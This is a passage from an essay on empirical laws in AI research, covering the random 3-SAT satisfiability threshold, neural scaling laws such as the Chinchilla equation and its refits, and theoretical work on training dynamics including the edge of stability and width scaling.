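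Scaling laws are aggregate laws, like the Gutenberg-Richter law, so we should expect them to have similar limits. It is harder to say whether networks also have something like rigidity, a simple property that nearly all of them share and from which an equation follows. Geologists had no reason to expect such a property before they found it.

People who study networks can repeat experiments at will, an advantage they have over both geophysicists and biologists. Geophysicists had to wait 19 years for one result at Parkfield, and they cannot rerun the 1966 earthquake there with a different foreshock. To check a claim about small networks, researchers can train a hundred of them from different random starting values and count how many behave as claimed. This advantage shrinks with the largest models, because training is so expensive that a developer may do it only once. Researchers then have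 a single history to study, much as geophysicists do, although they can still test the finished model as often as they like.

The disadvantage is again that engineers keep changing AI systems. A rate of plate motion averaged over three million years still predicts what satellites measure today, and an earthquake catalogue becomes more useful the longer someone keeps it. Measurements of language models become outdated much faster. A language model in use is an open system because its users can type anything, so it makes sense to test it on the work it will do. But a company may have replaced its model by the time the tests are over, whereas an aquifer will still be the same aquifer.

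## Quantitative laws found by experiment on computing systems

In 1991 and 1992, shortly before Herbert Simon said that AI had no laws of motion, two groups of AI researchers measured how hard randomly generated logic puzzles are for a search program. They found that the difficulty peaks at a critical value, and one group gave a figure for that value. Since 2020, other researchers have fitted equations to the loss of neural networks. Both quantitative results came from the kind of experiment Simon recommended.

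### Where the hard puzzles are

The puzzles are examples of 3-SAT, a form of the satisfiability problem. Each one has n variables, which can be true or false, and a list of conditions called clauses. Each clause states a value for three of the variables and requires at least one of them to have its stated value, for instance "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true". The puzzle, or formula, is satisfiable if some assignment of values meets every clause. There are 2ⁿ assignments, and every known method takes time that grows exponentially with n in the worst case. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for many other problems, such as timetabling.

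Yet programs often solve typical examples of such problems quickly. In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor generated random examples of several problems, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match, and ran a search program on each. The program soon found a solution when there were few constraints, because many solutions existed. When there were many constraints, every attempt failed early, so the program soon established that there was no solution. The hard examples lay at the boundary between these two cases, where the chance of a solution drops abruptly and many near-solutions mislead the search.

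Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, made a cleaner measurement for 3-SAT. They varied r, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. Cook and Mitchell (1997), in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*, describe the results for formulas with 50 variables. The program used in the experiment tries a value for one variable, works out the consequences and backtracks when it meets a contradiction. It solved most formulas very quickly when r was below 3. Formulas with r above 6 were only moderately hard, but those in between were far harder. Difficulty peaked at about 4.3, near the ratio at which half the formulas were satisfiable. Other researchers found the same pattern with a substantially different program.

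The peak at 50 variables could have been an effect of the formulas' small size. Larrabee and Tsuji therefore tested larger formulas in *Evidence for a Satisfiability Threshold for Random 3CNF Formulas* (1992). As the number of variables grew, the share of satisfiable formulas rose at every ratio below 4.2 and fell at every ratio above it. A threshold should produce this pattern, in which the gradual decline seen in small formulas turns into a step.

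The measured ratio held up better than some of the general claims made alongside it. Cheeseman and his co-authors reported that 2-SAT, the easy version with two variables per clause, has no such boundary. They hoped boundaries would help explain why some problems are hard and others easy. In 1992 Vašek Chvátal and Bruce Reed proved that 2-SAT does have a threshold, at exactly one clause per variable. Cheeseman's group also found that random formulas got easier as the clauses got longer, though they suspected their method was the cause. According to Cook and Mitchell, the peak in difficulty is much higher for longer clauses.

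### A crude bound and a prediction from physics

One can find a limit on the threshold without any experiment. A clause rules out only one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so a given assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. It satisfies all rn clauses with probability (7/8)^(rn). Since there are 2ⁿ assignments, the expected number of solutions is

2ⁿ(7/8)^(rn)

The chance that a formula has at least one solution cannot be larger than this. As n grows, the expression shrinks to zero if ln 2 + r ln(7/8) is negative, that is, if

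r > ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19

Almost every large formula with more than 5.19 clauses per variable is unsatisfiable, but experiments put the threshold lower, near 4.26. The first figure is higher because it is derived from the average number of solutions, and a very few formulas have so many solutions that they dominate that average. With 1,000 variables and 5,000 clauses, for example, the average is about 120 billion, although hardly any such formula has a solution.

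The crude bound works better for longer clauses. Kirkpatrick, Gyorgyi and colleagues, in *The Statistical Mechanics of k-Satisfaction*, compared it with early measurements based on 10,000 random formulas per point:

| Variables per clause | Crude bound | Measured threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.41 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 5.19 | 4.17 |
| 4 | 10.74 | 9.75 |
| 5 | 21.83 | 20.9 |
| 6 | 44.01 | 43.2 |

Their figure of 4.17 for 3-SAT is lower than others because they extrapolated from a different curve, a problem that can affect any law found by curve fitting. The ratio at which half the formulas are satisfiable depends on the number of variables, n, so researchers have to extrapolate to infinite n to find the threshold. Kirkpatrick and colleagues fitted 4.17 + 3.1/n^(2/3), while James Crawford and Larry Auton fitted 4.24 + 6/n. For 100 variables the two curves give almost the same ratio, 4.31 and 4.30,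 but they lead to different thresholds.

Physicists tried to calculate the number instead. They treated the variables as tiny magnets that point up or down and the number of violated clauses as an energy, which makes a formula resemble a spin glass, a disordered magnetic material. In their cavity method, they remove a clause and assume the variables it connected are then independent, because those variables are usually far apart in the rest of the formula. This assumption fails near the threshold, where the solutions form separate clusters, so the physicists applied the same reasoning to the clusters. The threshold should be the ratio at which the last clusters disappear. Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina, in *Threshold Values of Random K-SAT from the Cavity Method*, give 4.267 for 3-SAT. They checked that their assumptions were consistent with one another but could not prove them, and called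 the method heuristic.

### Proofs of the threshold

Mathematicians were far behind, and by 2002 had shown only that a threshold for 3-SAT must lie between 3.26 and 4.506, according to *The random K-satisfiability problem*. In 1999 Ehud Friedgut had proved that the drop from satisfiable to unsatisfiable is sharp for large n, but his theorem did not show that the position of the drop approaches a fixed value as n increases.

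Ding, Sly and Sun (2014), in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, proved that the threshold converges to the value the physicists had predicted for all clauses longer than some fixed length. For long clauses, the crude bound is too high by only about half a clause per variable. The proof does not cover clauses of length three.

In 2026 two proofs extended the result to all clause lengths of three or more, the first by Carenini (2026) and the second by an AI model at OpenAI. The OpenAI proof was hard to follow, so Gamarnik (2026) rewrote it for human readers in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*. The proof uses frozen variables, which have the same value in every solution. Adding a three-variable clause makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable only if all three variables are frozen at the values the clause forbids. If half the variables are frozen,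 the chance of this is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. Suppose instead that the variables form two equal groups, with all the frozen ones in the first, and that each clause uses variables from only one group. Half the new clauses then fall in the first group, where each has a (1/2)³ chance of making the formula unsatisfiable, so the overall chance is 1 in 16.

Keeping clauses within groups therefore never makes a formula more likely to be satisfiable, so a large random formula is at least as likely to be satisfiable as two smaller, separate ones are to be satisfiable together. As formulas grow, the point where the probability of satisfiability drops can fall only by a correction that shrinks with size. It also cannot rise forever, so it must settle at a limit. This argument shows that a threshold exists but does not give its value.

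The threshold for 3-SAT is still in doubt. Lundow and Markström (2017), in *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT*, tested up to four million formulas at each ratio. The ratio at which half were satisfiable fell from 4.290 for 100 variables to 4.262 for 375, and by 200 variables it was already slightly below the physicists' 4.267. If it never rises again, which nobody has proved, the physicists' value is too high by about 0.1 per cent. They also showed that extrapolating from small formulas can easily mislead. A parabola fitted to 2-SAT results for 100 to 250 variables matched the data well but gave a threshold of 1.15, although the proved value is 1.

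This is a quantitative law, and researchers found it by running programs. The same threshold applies to every large random formula, whichever program or machine solves it. A critic in the tradition of Kukla could fairly object that the threshold is a mathematical fact about formulas rather than a law about computing systems, but the peak in difficulty concerns how programs behave. Nobody has proved that reasonable programs must struggle at that peak, and the threshold cannot fully explain the difficulty. In a related problem, XOR-SAT, the solutions form the same kind of clusters, but a program can solve it quickly with ordinary algebra.

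### Puzzles that engineers need to solve

Engineers use satisfiability programs to check chip designs, and the formulas they need to solve are not random. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) notes that modern programs efficiently solve many very large industrial formulas but fail on most random formulas, even relatively small ones. An engineer who used the ratio of clauses to variables to predict how hard a chip design would be to check could therefore be badly wrong.

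One difference is that the variables of industrial formulas form communities, and most clauses contain variables from only one community. In *A Model of Random Industrial SAT* (2019), such formulas tend to have a lower threshold, as one would expect from the argument about frozen variables. But community structure does not explain why programs find industrial formulas easy. In *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016), Mull, Fremont and Seshia proved that formulas with good communities are still NP-hard in the worst case, and their experiments with artificial formulas suggest that some other structure makes real industrial formulas easier.

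The law therefore holds for what Weaver called disorganised complexity. Researchers can say that their programs exploit some structure in the formulas engineers care about, but not exactly what that structure is. Simon's forecast fits these formulas better than random ones.

### An equation for a network's loss

The text that a language model learns from is organised too, but the model's loss is an average over many tokens, and averages often behave more simply than what they summarise. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early scaling laws for language models in 2020. They built the same program at many sizes and plotted the results, which Simon's generation had hardly ever done. Simon and colleagues list such laws beside those of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke as simple empirical laws that may come before a deeper theory.

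The most widely used form comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and L the loss on new text. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because text, like the biased coin, is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the scale of these terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling N cuts the second term by 21 per cent.

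Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the equation gives

L = 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

which is a perplexity of about 7. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used roughly the same amount of computation, but with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Its data term is 0.25 and its total loss 1.99. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests, although it was only a quarter of the size.

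### How to divide a computing budget

Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger network and more data. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that a developer with ten times the computation should make the network about 5.4 times as large and use about 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. By their estimate, GPT-3 had been trained on too little data for its size. OpenAI had trained its 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter for their own model, Chinchilla.

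Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Developers normally reduce it towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, so their figures for short runs came from networks that had not yet benefited from smaller steps. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both results and found a different explanation. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the computation done in the network's last layer, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start for small models, and not tuned the training settings to each model size. When Porian and colleagues corrected these problems, they got Hoffmann's result, and carefully reducing the learning rate was not essential.

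Two groups each fitted good curves to their own data but gave developers very different advice. The difference came from how they trained and measured small models, where a minor omission can change the slope, and extrapolation then magnified the discrepancy.

Hoffmann's constants also had problems. He and his colleagues had estimated the best division of a compute budget in three ways, and only the third used the equation. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from the paper's plots and tried to repeat the third estimate. The published constants did not fit these data and disagreed with the results of the other two methods. The stated uncertainty was also implausibly small, since achieving it would have taken over 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the fitting program had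 stopped too early and that rounding had increased the error. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises Chinchilla's data term from 0.142 to 0.163.

The new constants were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For Chinchilla, the refitted equation gives

L = 1.82 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

The total changes by less than 2 per cent, but the part due to limited data falls by more than half. The best division of Chinchilla's budget also changes, from about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens with the published constants to about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens with the new ones. The new division is close to what DeepMind had built using the other two methods.

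The mistake would have made little difference to performance. According to the refitted equation, the smaller network would have reached a loss of 1.980 instead of 1.974. The loss is almost flat near its minimum, so very different combinations of size and data do nearly equally well. This makes the law dependable for predicting the loss but much less dependable for attributing it to particular causes. A researcher who wants to know how much a lack of data raises a network's loss needs the separate terms, which the fit determines least well.

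### What the constants depend on

Estimates of five constants can depend on how they are fitted, even when the program runs correctly. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts from each of 4,500 points on a grid of possible values, improves each guess step by step and keeps the best result. It uses many starting points because a search from a single point may settle on a poor solution. The estimates also depend on how error is measured. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports fits to 217 of the Chinchilla runs. Two programs agreed to three decimal places when they measured errors in the loss itself, but the estimates changed when the errors were in the logarithm of the loss.

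The choice of training runs can matter even more. If a developer always uses 20 tokens per parameter, N and D rise together, and it is hard to tell which reduced the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares runs with a fixed ratio to runs that vary N and D separately. On RedPajama, a large collection of mostly web text, the fitted A was about 187,000 with the fixed ratio and 119 when N and D varied separately. The exponents changed too, so the curves differed much less than these figures suggest, but an A that can change a thousandfold should not be given a physical meaning.

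The constants also depend on the text. The same study gives an E of 2.40 for RedPajama and 1.37 for Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-like passages written by a language model. The lower value makes sense if such passages are easier to predict than ordinary web pages. E therefore describes a particular collection of text and the way a developer divides it into tokens, not language in general.

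The equation can still be a law, just as Hooke's law holds for springs of different stiffness. But an equation with five adjustable constants can fit many smoothly falling curves, so a good fit is not strong evidence that it is right. The parabola fitted to 2-SAT also looked good until someone compared its limit with the proved value. Nobody has proved a value for E, so the best test is to predict the loss of a much larger network before training it.

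### Predictions from small runs

OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. This is impressive because a flexible curve fitted to small models could easily have been wrong when extrapolated that far. But OpenAI was reporting on its own forecast, and developers have little reason to publish forecasts that fail.

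The forecast was possible because OpenAI trained the small models in the same way as the large one. When developers change the data or the architecture, they have to fit the law again. They also use the law to estimate roughly how much higher the loss will be if they choose a smaller model than the one with the lowest loss. Small models are cheaper to run, so many companies train them on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

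By 2025 developers were spending much more computation on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that succeed. The Chinchilla equation does not cover this stage. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues studied it in a 2025 paper based on more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling as computation increases. They predicted the rest of a run from its early part, up to 100,000 processor hours. But the ceiling depended on the training recipe, and a recipe that is ahead after a short run may have a lower ceiling, so a developer who compares recipes only on short runs can choose the wrong one.

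### From loss to abilities

Users care whether a model can answer a question or write a working program, and they cannot read this directly from a forecast of the loss. This is partly because a smooth improvement in the loss can look like the sudden appearance of an ability. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p¹⁰, which rises from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent to 60 per cent as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95. Researchers can avoid some of these jumps, but not all, by using a finer measure than whole answers.

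Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes with the loss. The relationship was close to a straight line, after a suitable transformation, in 39 per cent of cases, so a developer who assumed a straight line for a new task would have been wrong more often than right. The share of abilities that can ever be predicted may differ from this figure, because some of the other tasks may follow a different curve, and tasks on which small models can only guess give a forecaster nothing to extrapolate from. The paper also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

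On some tasks, performance even gets worse with scale before it gets better. OpenAI's GPT-4 report gives the example of hindsight neglect, a task in which a model has to judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it, but GPT-4 did very well, so extrapolating the earlier trend would have given the wrong prediction.

Other forecasts have succeeded. In the same report, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the research institute Ai2 predicted the performance of larger models from small ones that used about 1 per cent as much computation. They first predicted the loss on a test's correct answers, then converted that loss into accuracy. Their predictions were within two percentage points on four multiple-choice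 tests, but less accurate on four others.

Results on loss as a predictor of ability are more encouraging. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes 2025 work by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in which models with the same loss had similar abilities even if they differed in size, architecture or training settings. This held only when the training data was the same, so two developers with different data cannot compare their models' abilities by comparing losses. A model trained on a lot of poetry might have the same average loss as one trained on a lot of computer code, despite having different abilities. The dependence on data fits Lillicrap and Kording's view that most of what a network knows comes from its data.

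### Laws and trends

Many of the best-known numbers about AI describe how performance changes with calendar time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. But in *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR found a doubling time of 131 days when it fitted the trend to models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

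The choice of starting year greatly affects a forecast. If models can do one-hour tasks today, in two years they will manage tasks of about 11 hours if the length doubles every seven months, or about 290 hours (seven working weeks) if it doubles every 89 days.

METR's curve is a trend rather than a law. A law can involve time, as Omori's law of aftershocks does, but the passage of time does not itself make models better. Companies improve them by spending more on computation, collecting data and inventing methods, and the curve records the combined pace of this work. If every developer stopped work for a year, the length of tasks that models can complete would stop increasing. A scaling law would be unaffected by such a pause, because it relates the loss to quantities that a developer can set. In Woodward's terms, a developer can intervene on N or D and use the equation to predict the resulting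 loss.

Over a short period, a trend may still predict better than a law whose inputs nobody knows. To forecast the models of 2028 with a scaling law, one also has to guess how much computation companies will buy by then, which means relying on another trend. Forecasters who use METR's curve are in effect assuming that spending and invention will continue at their recent pace. They would do better to state this assumption, because they could then say what would change their forecast.

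These laws differ in what stays constant. In random satisfiability, the ratio does not depend on the solver, the machine or, for large formulas, the number of variables. In scaling laws, the general shape of the curve stays the same, but the constants hold only for a particular dataset and training method. Developers can still use these laws to plan training runs costing millions of dollars. Simon's equation for short-term memory met a higher standard because psychologists had measured its constants separately, whereas researchers have measured α and β only by fitting the curve that these constants are supposed to explain. In METR's data, growth has been roughly exponential, but the rate, which forecasters need, has changed over time.

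## Deriving laws of deep learning from first principles

Simon and colleagues hope that theorists will be able to calculate the exponents of scaling laws from the training rule instead of fitting them to data. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response from a researcher in the field, points out that physicists usually discovered special cases first and the general law later. Deep learning researchers, by contrast, had the general law from the start, because they wrote the training rule themselves.

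Five bodies of research make Simon and colleagues optimistic. Theorists can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly, and they have found that networks become simpler in certain limits, such as infinite width. Experimenters have found equations that relate a few overall quantities. Theorists also understand how some training settings should change when others do. Networks with different designs and data are often alike in certain respects.

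Three of the seven requirements that Simon and colleagues set for the theory concern its form: it must be mathematical, make predictions that simple experiments can check, and be explicit about where it stops working. They expect it to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks, and they accept this to keep the account of the rest simple. The defenders of the physical symbol system hypothesis, by contrast, had to accommodate exceptions after they were discovered.

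Learning mechanics mostly avoids Herbert Simon's 1993 objection to theorems because it aims at average-case predictions. Others in the field share Simon's objection. According to the announcement of *Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning (Sci4DL)*, a 2026 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rigorous theorems have so far covered only over-simplified settings. The workshop promotes controlled experiments instead.

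### A network with two parameters

A deep linear network is an ordinary network without the simple rule that each unit applies to its total. The smallest one multiplies its input x by a parameter a and then by a parameter b. Suppose it should learn to multiply by s. If the loss is (s − ab)²/2 and the training steps are very small, the parameters change according to

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

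Both a² and b² then grow at the rate 2ab(s − ab), so the difference a² − b² never changes. Like the conservation of energy, this conservation law follows from a symmetry, which here is that doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. Larger networks have similar symmetries and conserved quantities. The law is exact only for infinitely small steps. With a step size η, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(s − ab)², so with η = 0.1 and an error s − ab of 1, the difference shrinks by 1 per cent.

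If a and b start equal and small, their product p obeys dp/dt = 2p(s − p), so p hardly changes at first, then rises quickly and levels off at s. Starting from p = 0.001 with a step size of 0.01, p reaches half of s in about 100 steps when s is 4, and about 350 when s is 1. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, with suitable inputs and starting values, a large linear network splits into independent pieces like this one, each for a different pattern in the data, and learns the strongest patterns first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complicated ones. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* mentions the related idea that a language model's smooth loss curve may be the sum of many small S-shaped jumps.

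These are almost literally laws of motion, but for a system that can only compute linear functions of its input. Theorists can instead keep the nonlinear units and assume that the parameters barely change during training, which also makes the equations solvable. Simon and colleagues admit that nobody has a general solvable model that avoids both simplifications, although some special cases can be solved.

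### Training at the edge of stability

The best example of a law that experimenters found and theorists then partly derived concerns the learning rate. Near the bottom of a valley, a loss often looks like a quadratic, L = λθ²/2, where λ is the curvature and θ the distance from the bottom. The slope is λθ, so one step of the training rule gives

θ(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)θ(t)

If ηλ is less than 1, θ shrinks smoothly. Between 1 and 2, it jumps from one side of the valley to the other but still gets closer to the bottom. Above 2, each jump takes it further away. Training on this quadratic therefore diverges when

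λ > 2/η

The loss (θ − 3)² from the start of the report has a curvature of 2. A step size of 0.1 multiplies the error by 0.8, but a step size of 1.1 would multiply it by −1.2, so the loss would rise from 9 to 12.96 on the first step.

A network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks of three designs to classify small photographs, using several learning rates and computing the slope from the whole training set at each step. The sharpness rose during training until it reached about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered at or just above that limit, although one might expect a sensible learning rate to keep it well below. The loss kept falling over the longer run. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability.

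The quadratic model explains the number but not the hovering, since above 2/η it predicts an explosion. It leaves out the fact that curvature changes from place to place. A loss with two parameters can illustrate what happens:

L = yx²/2 − cy

Here y is the curvature in the x direction, and c is a positive constant. A training step multiplies x by 1 − ηy and adds η(c − x²/2) to y. While x is small, the curvature rises steadily. Once the curvature passes 2/η, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude, and when x² exceeds 2c the curvature falls again. With η = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the two effects balance at a curvature of 20, with x alternating between 1 and −1. Alex Damian and colleagues gave a general version of this argument in 2022. According to Simon and colleagues, later work along these lines predicts the path of the parameters quantitatively, and the predictions closely match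 experiments.

In the example, the curvature rises only because of the term −cy, which is assumed, so the derivation covers only the second half of the phenomenon. Theorists have proved that sharpness rises in deep linear networks, but Simon and colleagues say that nobody has a quantitative explanation for realistic networks.

Even so, this law is better founded than the Chinchilla equation in one respect. Theorists calculated the 2 in 2/η rather than fitting it to data, so it doesn't change with the dataset. A researcher can also halve the learning rate and check whether the plateau doubles, which makes this a good law by Woodward's standard. But developers of large models estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, and theorists have not fully extended the account to this case.

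It is also unclear what the sharpness indicates about the finished network. Some researchers think solutions in flat valleys do better on new examples. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* doubts this and suggests that flatness is a proxy for a more basic property that nobody has identified.

Other laws of this kind describe the trained network. When a network learns to sort inputs into classes, the vectors in its last hidden layer cluster around an average for each class, and these averages are equally far apart. With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle, and with four, a regular tetrahedron. Experimenters discovered this in 2020, and theorists soon explained it as the arrangement that minimises the usual loss plus a small penalty on large parameters.

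### Lazy and rich networks

When theorists let the number of units in each layer go to infinity, the result depends on how they scale down the network's output as the layers widen.

Suppose n = 10,000 units each contribute a number of size about 1, with random signs at the start. Their total has size about √n = 100. If the network divides the total by √n, the output starts at a size of about 1. Training can then raise the output by 1 by raising the total by 100, an average change of only 0.01 per unit. If the network divides by n instead, the output starts near zero, and raising it by 1 requires an average change of 1 per unit.

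As n grows, the units in the first design have to change less and less. In the limit, the network learns its task while its internal activations stay almost as they were at the start. Theorists call such a network lazy. Because its equations are linear in the parameters, theorists can solve them and predict the network's error on new examples. In the second design, the units must change substantially, and the network can develop features suited to its data. Theorists call this the rich regime.

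Finite networks behave similarly. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 units learned to imitate one with three. With its output multiplied by 0.1, the larger network's units grew and clustered around the directions of the smaller network's three units. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Simon and colleagues compare this to a material that deforms in proportion to a small force but changes its internal structure under a large one.

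The lazy limit shows how mathematical convenience can mislead. It was the first limit in which theorists could solve the training of a wide network, but it leaves out feature learning, which most tasks need, and it often overestimates how much data a network requires. Theorists recognised this and looked for another limit. The equations are correct for the networks they describe, so someone who had seen only the equations might not have noticed the problem.

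### Tuning a small model to train a large one

The analysis of width helps developers choose a learning rate for training a large model. Trying many values at full size would be extremely expensive, so they would prefer to find the best value on a small model and use it on the large one. But with the usual settings, the best value falls as the network gets wider.

To see why, suppose an output is the sum of n activations of size about 1, each multiplied by its own parameter. A training step changes every parameter in proportion to its activation, so all n changes push the output in the same direction, and it moves n times as far as it would with one unit. With a squared loss and a single example, the curvature is n, and by the rule above training diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2/n. This limit is about 0.008 for 256 units and 0.0005 for 4,096.

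The full theory, by Greg Yang and colleagues, writes the learning rate as

η = η₀ × widthᶜ

and asks which exponents c, for each kind of parameter, keep training from stalling or exploding as the width grows. They found that every acceptable choice leads to one of two types of limit. In one the features stay frozen, as in a lazy network, while in the other they develop. Since developers want features to develop, the analysis tells them how to scale the settings. They still have to find η₀ by experiment, but they can do so on a small model. When Yang and colleagues trained language models of different widths, the best learning rate fell with width under the usual settings and stayed nearly constant under the new ones, which they called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP.

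Simon and colleagues compare such results with the Reynolds number in fluid physics. An engineer can use a pipe's width and a fluid's speed, density and viscosity to calculate whether the flow will be turbulent, without solving for the turbulence itself. Other rules for training settings are similar. If a developer using the basic training method makes each batch of examples four times as large, the learning rate should also quadruple. For methods such as Adam, which adapt the step for each parameter, theory suggests doubling the learning rate instead.

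The theory of width does not fully explain why the transfer works so well, because it describes what happens as width goes to infinity, while developers need the best learning rate to settle at widths they can test. There is some evidence that it does so because a few properties of the network settle quickly as width grows. Depth is less well understood. Theorists can scale each layer's contribution by 1/depth or by 1/√depth, and these give different limits. With 1/depth, the signal changes smoothly from layer to layer, while with 1/√depth it changes partly at random. Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

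### The Discretization Hypothesis

A theory of infinite networks is useful only if real networks resemble them. Simon and colleagues call this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis. It treats a real network as an approximation of an infinitely large one, much as a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere by dividing it into cells. Smaller cells reduce the weather model's error, and the hypothesis holds that making a network larger improves it mainly by reducing the same kind of error. Imbue (2026), a company affiliated with Jamie Simon, notes that modern widths of around 10,000 make infinite-width approximations meaningful as they were not before. An average over 10,000 random units typically differs from its expected value by only about 1 per cent of the standard deviation between units.

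The order in which theorists take the limits also matters. If the number of parameters goes to infinity while the amount of data stays fixed, the network can fit every training example perfectly, and no scaling law for model size remains. To study scaling laws, theorists probably have to increase both at a fixed ratio.

According to Simon and colleagues, showing that finite size brings a general benefit that cannot be obtained in any other way could refute the hypothesis. This is hard to show because no experiment can try every alternative. If narrow networks were better than wide ones at ignoring mistakes in their training data, a defender could reply that a wide network with a suitable penalty on large parameters would do just as well. If that failed, some other penalty might work. A better test would be to measure how quickly a network's behaviour approaches the predicted limit as it gets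 wider, because the rate the theory predicts could be wrong.

Removing a single parameter ruined Mistral-7B, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the network roughly approximates a smooth limit. Groups of units can specialise in the rich limit, but a group in an infinite network contains infinitely many units, so no single unit should be indispensable. One parameter in one model does not refute a claim about most practical networks, but it suggests that averages over units may miss something.

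The hypothesis contains no numbers, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has made it precise or proved it. They also say that little mathematical work on large models makes sense without it. It is a law of qualitative structure. Newell and Simon thought every science needs such laws, and the mathematical theory of deep learning seems to need one too.

### Where scaling exponents might come from

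Theorists have several explanations for why the loss follows a power law, and they differ in what the exponent depends on.

One explanation is geometrical. Suppose the data vary in d independent ways and a network with N parameters divides the space of inputs into about N cells, approximating the right answer by a flat piece in each. The width of a cell is then proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a flat piece grows with the square of the width, and a squared loss with the fourth power, so the loss falls as

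N^(−4/d)

Halving the loss takes twice as many parameters if d is 4 and about a thousand times as many if d is 40.

Another explanation for power laws relies on superposition. When a network represents more features than it has units, the features have to share directions, so they interfere. The average squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, so doubling the network's width halves the interference. On this explanation, a power law can appear even if there is none in the data.

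A third, from Eric Michaud and colleagues, assumes that a task consists of many skills or facts and that the kth most common one appears with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)). A network that has learned the n most common ones fails on the rest, and the loss from these is proportional to n^(−a). If each skill takes a fixed number of parameters, the exponent for model size is a. If the network instead has to see each skill a fixed number of times in training, the exponent for data is a/(1 + a), which is smaller than a.

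One can compare this last prediction with the Chinchilla equation. If a is the published exponent for size, the exponent for data should be 0.25, which is fairly close to the published 0.28. Before the correction, this would have looked like weak evidence for the account. But in the corrected fit, the exponent for data is larger than the one for size. This counts against the simplest version of the account, but only weakly, because the exponents are uncertain and a real network need not learn skills so neatly.

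All of these explanations predict that the loss follows a power law, so finding one doesn't favour any of them. Biologists had the same problem when three incompatible proposals for the genetic code all gave twenty amino acids. Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues have also found power laws in networks trained on random walks, where the data contain no obvious power law. A better test is to predict the exponent from measurements made beforehand. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* argues that such a prediction would be valuable because the exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training method, so a theory that was wrong about any of them would be unlikely to predict it correctly.

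### Predicting an exponent from the text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) tried to derive the exponent that governs the effect of more training data. They started from the fact that words further back in a text give weaker clues about the next word. To learn from a weak clue, a network needs enough text to distinguish it from chance.

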